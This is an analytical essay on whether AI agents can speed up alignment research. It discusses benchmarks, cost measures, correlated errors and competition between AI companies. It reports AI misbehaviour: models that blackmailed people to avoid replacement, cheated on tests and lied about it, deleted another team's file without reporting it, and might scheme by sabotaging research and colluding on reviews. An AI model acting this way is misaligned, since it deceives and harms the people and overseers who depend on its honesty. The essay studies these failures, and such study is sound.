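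The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. Both agents added caveats to their papers and carried on rather than starting again.

Two papers are a very small sample. If agents succeeded half the time, they would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. But neither paper came close to succeeding, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

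Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for both of these papers, the same model that outscored 28 researchers in Anthropic's August study. The model had different software and instructions in the two studies, but the results probably differed so much because the tasks did. An agent with a reliable score can try 150 methods, most of them bad, and keep the best. Without a reliable score, it has to judge for itself whether an approach is failing, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' papers did badly.

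### How fast the tool is improving

Each of these tests measures models at one point in time, and the models tested were a few months old by the end of 2026. The best-known measure of the trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of tasks that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. For public models, it has reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

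This length is called a time horizon. It refers to how long a task takes a skilled person, and the model itself may need much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

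Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, would still fail 20% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 64-hour tasks.

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. The cost of sequencing a genome happened to fall at about the same rate during its steepest decline, between 2007 and 2009. But a time horizon doesn't measure cost. A 30-hour task also isn't equivalent to ten three-hour tasks, because the difficulty may lie in keeping a long piece of work on track.

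The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. METR (2026) had already warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, because the best models could do most of its tasks. Correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The harder tasks added in November should reduce this sensitivity.

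A more serious doubt is whether METR's trend applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates were converted from a general index of AI capability rather than measured by METR, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. The gap is still too large to ignore, and Naam says it is growing.

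METR's newer tests of judgement are the most relevant to alignment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Wen and colleagues concluded in April that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, agents are improving fastest at having and testing ideas, just as that work is becoming less of a bottleneck. The newest models may not have changed this much. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

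### Looking for a unit of output

The evidence does not yet show a cost curve like sequencing's. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour in April, and Chen and colleagues' cost roughly $4 an hour in August. But the $22 includes the computing that the agents used for their experiments, while the $4 covers only the fees for running Claude, so much of the apparent 80% fall may come from what each figure counts.

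Even a consistent figure would only be the price of an input. An hour of an agent's time may produce a useful method or nothing at all, as may an hour of a person's. The genome project's nine cents was the price of a letter that met the accuracy standard, with failed reads and gap-closing included. A similar figure for alignment research would be:

cost per checked result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / share of attempts that pass

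Suppose an AI agent's attempt costs $100, checking it costs $500, and one attempt in ten passes. Each result that passes then costs $6,000. If the agents became free, it would still cost $5,000, because all ten attempts would need checking. The cost per agent-hour would have fallen to zero, but the cost per checked result would have fallen by only a sixth.

The unit also needs a definition of "pass". An attempt could pass if it closes half the gap to a perfect score on a withheld test of one named fault in one named model, with no measurable loss of other abilities. Someone who didn't build the agents would have to confirm the result, and the cost of reaching a pass would have to include failed attempts, GPUs and people's time. Researchers could then repeat the same job with each new generation of agents and plot the cost.

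| Result | Output | How it was checked | Cost reported | Compares generations of AI on the same job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Share of the gap recovered | Hidden labels, with unlimited tries | About $18,000 in all | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Share of the safety gap closed | Withheld benchmarks and tests of other abilities | About $4 per agent-hour, without GPUs | No |
| Owen and Bye | Share of a human method's gain | Researchers reviewed every claim | 3,000 GPU-hours per model | Yes, but the newer models had probably seen the answer |
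| Kirgis and colleagues | A publishable paper | Authors of the original papers | Up to $3,000 per paper, without GPUs | No |
| METR's pilot | A faster program | Running time | Hours of human work | Yes |

The August study comes closest to this unit because it had withheld benchmarks, a check on other abilities, and enough information to estimate the price roughly. Five agents working for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each would have cost $960 per fault, excluding GPUs, the monitor and the people who prepared the benchmarks. The study doesn't show how that price changes as agents improve, since the main experiments all used agents of the same generation.

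In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours trying to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared how long people took to reach the same result with each tool, but that result was a faster program rather than a safer model, and METR counted hours of human work instead of total cost.

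An outside group could now combine the two designs, because Anthropic has published the software that ran its August agents. The group could give the same ten faults to an older model and a newer one and compare the cost of reaching the same withheld scores. At the reported rate, a full set of runs would cost less than $10,000 in fees per model generation. The comparison would measure results, but it would produce only a modest curve and would not stay useful for long, because small models' faults will soon be too easy and published benchmarks end up in training data.

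Progress in alignment research would not add up the way letters of DNA do. A million finished letters from one chromosome and a million from another made two million towards the genome project's total. Closing half the gap on deception and half the gap on flattery does not add up to one solved problem, and Chen and colleagues point out that fixing one fault can make another worse. A machine-checked proof is a checked result, as a finished letter of DNA was, but proofs vary so much in difficulty that a price per proof would mean little.

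AI companies may know more about the cost of results than they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. By contrast, anyone could check the genome project's progress by counting the letters in a public database.

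For open questions, a paper accepted by experts is the natural unit of measurement, but a poor one. Kirgis and colleagues note that Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at a leading conference in 2025, with people helping to prepare the manuscript. But a company can submit many papers and mention only those accepted. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on roughly one in four, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

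## What could keep cheaper research from finishing alignment work

AI agents could make alignment experiments very cheap without bringing the end of alignment work much closer. People may check results more slowly than agents produce them, or trust results that are wrong. The same agents help companies build more capable AI, which gives alignment researchers more to do. Competition between those companies may also pull effort away from alignment, whereas Celera and the public project were both trying to sequence the genome.

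### When only part of the work gets faster

Speeding up one part of a job helps less than people tend to expect, because the other parts take as long as before. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

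Suppose a 100-day alignment project spends 70 days on writing code and running experiments and 30 on choosing questions and checking answers. If AI agents do the coding and experiments 20 times faster, that work takes 3.5 days and the whole project takes 33.5. The overall speedup is S = 1 / (0.3 + 0.035), or about 3. Infinitely fast agents would only raise S to 3.3, because the other 30 days would remain.

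The genome project reached this limit near its end. In late 2002, a finished letter of DNA cost nine cents, and raw reads accounted for only about two of those cents, so even free reads would have cut the cost by less than a quarter.

Something similar seems to have happened in alignment research at Anthropic. Jan Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude took over almost all the coding for research during 2025. Yet in an informal poll late that year, managers of alignment research were willing to give up only 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If that was the most they would give up, the tools made their teams about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, a team that had spent a quarter of its time on coding would become about 1.3 times as productive if coding took no time. The tools have improved a lot since, so the gain is probably larger now.

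Scientists in other fields also find that AI speeds up some steps of their work more than others. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

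A longer list of hypotheses could help a laboratory choose better ones, but Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not looked at the quality of the hypotheses. About half the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. The same tendency would be bad for alignment research, where the safest projects are those on known faults that already have a benchmark.

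Physical experiments are less of a problem for alignment, because researchers can do nearly all of the work on computers. The time people spend checking AI output is more relevant. Among the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five. But checking probably takes longer on harder work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that academic scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for more scientific expertise.

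AI could do much of the checking too. If agents also did the remaining 30 days of the alignment project five times faster, the whole project would take 9.5 days, more than ten times faster than before. Leike suggests asking agents to replicate their most interesting results many times. He also thinks that agents with poor judgement could make up for it by trying many ideas and filtering the results, and says that his colleagues spend very little time on decisions based on research taste. Automating the checks is a good answer to the worry about speed, but it works only if the checks are right, and people would have to find that out some other way.

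### Mistakes that repetition does not remove

Reading the same DNA repeatedly corrected random errors, but not errors that a particular sequencing chemistry made every time. Ten copies of an AI model can likewise repeat the same errors, because they share weights, training data and training methods.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each with evidence that the next, more capable agent is not scheming. Suppose scheming and not scheming seemed equally likely beforehand, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the new agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

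Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the results would look just as reassuring for a scheming agent as for an honest one. The odds against the new agent scheming are then only about 10 to 1, or a 9% chance that it is. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave the risk at about 9%, but one good test of the theory could change it a lot.

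Each of the ten papers could be correct on its own terms, with the mistake arising only when their results are added up. Bowkis and colleagues also expect mistakes within the papers, and give several reasons why these would be harder for people to catch than a human colleague's, even if no agent is hostile. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that survive tend to be ones that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They can produce papers faster than anyone can read them carefully, and their arguments may eventually become too hard for people to follow.

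In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. That mistake harmed nobody, but a company that wrongly concludes a powerful AI system is safe may release it before anyone notices the error.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply that they used an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a fix worked in their experiments. That answers the objection for faults that already have good benchmarks. They accept that their results may not carry over to open-ended research, where Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to arise.

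### Carlsmith's plan for trusting AI researchers

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes the most thorough case that people could overcome these problems. He proposes aiming first for AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and the AI could then help with that. He thinks there is "a real shot" at it, but that people could fail because they can't judge the AI's work, because the AI is scheming, or because they don't devote enough time, data, money and computing power to the task.

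How well people can judge the work depends on what kind of research it is. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds, shown here in plainer words.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a score | By the score | Making a model flatter users less often |
| Ordinary science | By experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways |
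| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Working out which threats a safety assessment has to cover |

People have a good record of judging ordinary science but a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where experts disagree for decades. Carlsmith therefore wants to automate alignment experiments first, then use many of them to find out how people can judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use that AI to reach the right results. If a way of supervising the AI works when the answer is known, there is at least some reason to trust that method when nobody knows the answer.

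This order is sensible because it starts where people can find mistakes, but its last step is the weakest. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, which often have no agreed answer to compare with. Supervision that works on string theory might fail when the question is whether a new AI system is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments but are less confident that alignment experiments are easy to judge. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to present the results. A reader commenting on Leike's post makes the same point about coding agents, which make dozens of small judgements that nobody has time to check. On this view, people can't delegate the experiments without also delegating some of the judgement.

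Carlsmith accepts that combining varied evidence into a safety assessment is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this for the first AI systems used as researchers without major new ideas. Much of the disagreement is about that first assessment. If people do it well, they gain a large and fairly trustworthy workforce for later work, but if they do it badly, they may use untrustworthy agents to assess the next systems.

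Scalable oversight methods could make the assessment easier by using AI to help people supervise AI, for example by breaking a hard question into easier ones or having two AI systems debate it. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are related, as with the ten papers. They suggest that an agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies, which people would have time to check.

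Scheming makes all of this harder, and Bowkis and colleagues set it aside. A scheming agent might sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas, and other copies of it could give the sabotaged work a good review. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that current models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first AI systems able to do this research might not be either. If they were, people might detect and prevent the scheming, or use only work they could check very strictly. He says the last option "should scare us". Machine-checked proofs would be the kind of work best suited to that option.

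### The same tool for both kinds of research

Cheaper AI research can make the alignment problem bigger, because agents that run alignment experiments can also run experiments that make AI more capable. Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes in *Three types of automated alignment work* that the two kinds of experiments need very similar abilities. The Human Genome Project did not have this problem, because the genome stayed the same length as sequencing got cheaper.

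Suppose that progress in AI capabilities creates five units of new alignment work each month and that alignment researchers complete four. The ratio between them is:

alignment work completed / alignment work created = 4/5 = 0.8

If AI speeds up the research that creates alignment work and the research that completes it by the same factor, the backlog grows or shrinks faster but doesn't change direction. Suppose alignment researchers complete four units of work a month while five new ones are created, so the backlog grows by one unit a month. If both kinds of research become ten times faster, the ratio of completed to created work is still 0.8 (40/50), but the backlog grows by ten units a month. If alignment researchers had instead been completing five units for every four created, they would catch up ten times as fast.

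Agents may speed up alignment research less than capability research. If they do 70% of alignment research 20 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that alignment research as a whole becomes about three times faster. If they do 90% of capability research 20 times faster, capability research becomes almost seven times faster, and the ratio of alignment progress to capability progress falls from 0.8 to 0.35. These percentages are illustrative, but there are reasons to expect a difference in this direction.

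A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, makes a good case that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. A company can ultimately judge its capability research by objective measures such as revenue, but people have to judge alignment, and they may judge it wrongly. A company can also try again when capability research fails, but it may not get another chance after a serious alignment failure.

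Some of Carlsmith's arguments are more optimistic. Agents that cheat or flatter their supervisors are a nuisance in capability research too, so companies have a strong commercial reason to solve those problems. Alignment experiments also often need much less computing power than capability experiments. But he grants that the solutions might come too late, after AI has become far more capable.

Alignment researchers could gain ground if they had a larger share of the computing power. Suppose they have 10%, capability researchers have 90%, and each group's output is proportional to its share. Raising alignment's share to 20% doubles its output and cuts capability research by a ninth. If alignment researchers had been solving 0.8 problems for each new one that capability research created, they would now solve 1.8, and the backlog would start to shrink. The gain would be smaller wherever alignment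 research is waiting for people's judgement rather than for computers.

Slower capability work would help in those cases as well. Halving its pace doubles the ratio to 1.6 and gives people more time for whatever AI can't speed up. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important even if automation goes well. It is difficult for one company to manage alone. Mowshowitz's (2026) *An Alien Mind* paraphrases OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that OpenAI will hold back from further scaling when necessary, but that enforcing safety standards also requires international coordination. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he has written that political will for coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to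 7%.

### Leike's case for optimism

Leike is optimistic mainly because of what happened in 2025. Early that year, models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, were cheating on tests and lying, and most would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being replaced. He was nervous enough to write an internal Anthropic memo about it. The company then found that fairly simple changes to training worked very well. The rate of behaviour like the blackmail has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September.

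Leike's evidence suggests that alignment researchers were gaining ground in 2025, at least on faults they could see. If so, speeding up both alignment and capabilities research could be good for safety. He also argues that people only have to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust with it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. Since this is their own field, they should be able to understand what such a model does. He expects the model to emerge from many small improvements to existing ones, which would let people adjust their safeguards along the way.

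His main measure is automated auditing, the kind Petri does, and he calls it very imperfect. Researchers at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers and made little progress. He also warns that once AI automates research, it may improve so quickly that people have little time left.

Some later evidence is less encouraging. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Cheating on a hard task is very different from blackmail, so the result doesn't contradict Leike's figures, but it shows that fixing one fault can leave others in place.

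Leike and the sceptic don't refute each other, because Leike's evidence is about faults people can observe and the sceptic's argument is mostly about faults they can't. The sceptic seems to go too far in treating all evaluation of alignment as fallible judgement, since experiments and proofs can settle some questions. But Leike himself describes today's work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what their models do.

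### Competition over safety

Celera and the public project competed to produce the same sequence, while AI companies compete mainly to sell the most capable models. This competition can bring in money for alignment research, but it also gives each company a reason to hurry and to assign its best people and computers to capability work.

Public safety comparisons might give companies a reason to compete on safety too. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes AI models' results on 17 benchmarks. One of these measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repetitions of each version. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that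 another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and headlines about the ranking soon named them as the leaders. Businesses have good reason to avoid an agent that deletes their files, so an AI company can advertise a low score. To that extent, Gray Swan's tracker is a counterexample to the idea that AI companies compete only on capability. But it is too new for anyone to know whether it will change what the companies do.

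The scores are also less precise than they look. Each is an average over 25 scenarios, so cheating every time in one scenario adds four points to a model's score. The difference between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's could come from a single scenario. The gap between Google's two models is far too large to come from one scenario, and suggests that a company can do well with one model while selling another that cheats most of the time.

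Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but companies can still train their models on similar tasks, and the models may recognise that they are being tested. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a warning in its headline that a model which cheats when little is at stake is likely to cause worse trouble when more is. That seems plausible, but a model that behaves well on ordinary office tasks may still behave badly when it has the chance to do something much more serious. Competition of this kind is likely to work best on the faults that customers notice, which companies already have the most reason to fix.

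Biologists needed only one group to win the race to sequence the genome. In a race for AI safety, if powerful systems could cause a catastrophe, every company that builds them has to make its own systems safe. OpenAI's 0.8% result won't reduce cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash unless OpenAI explains how it achieved that, or Google's customers start asking for the same.
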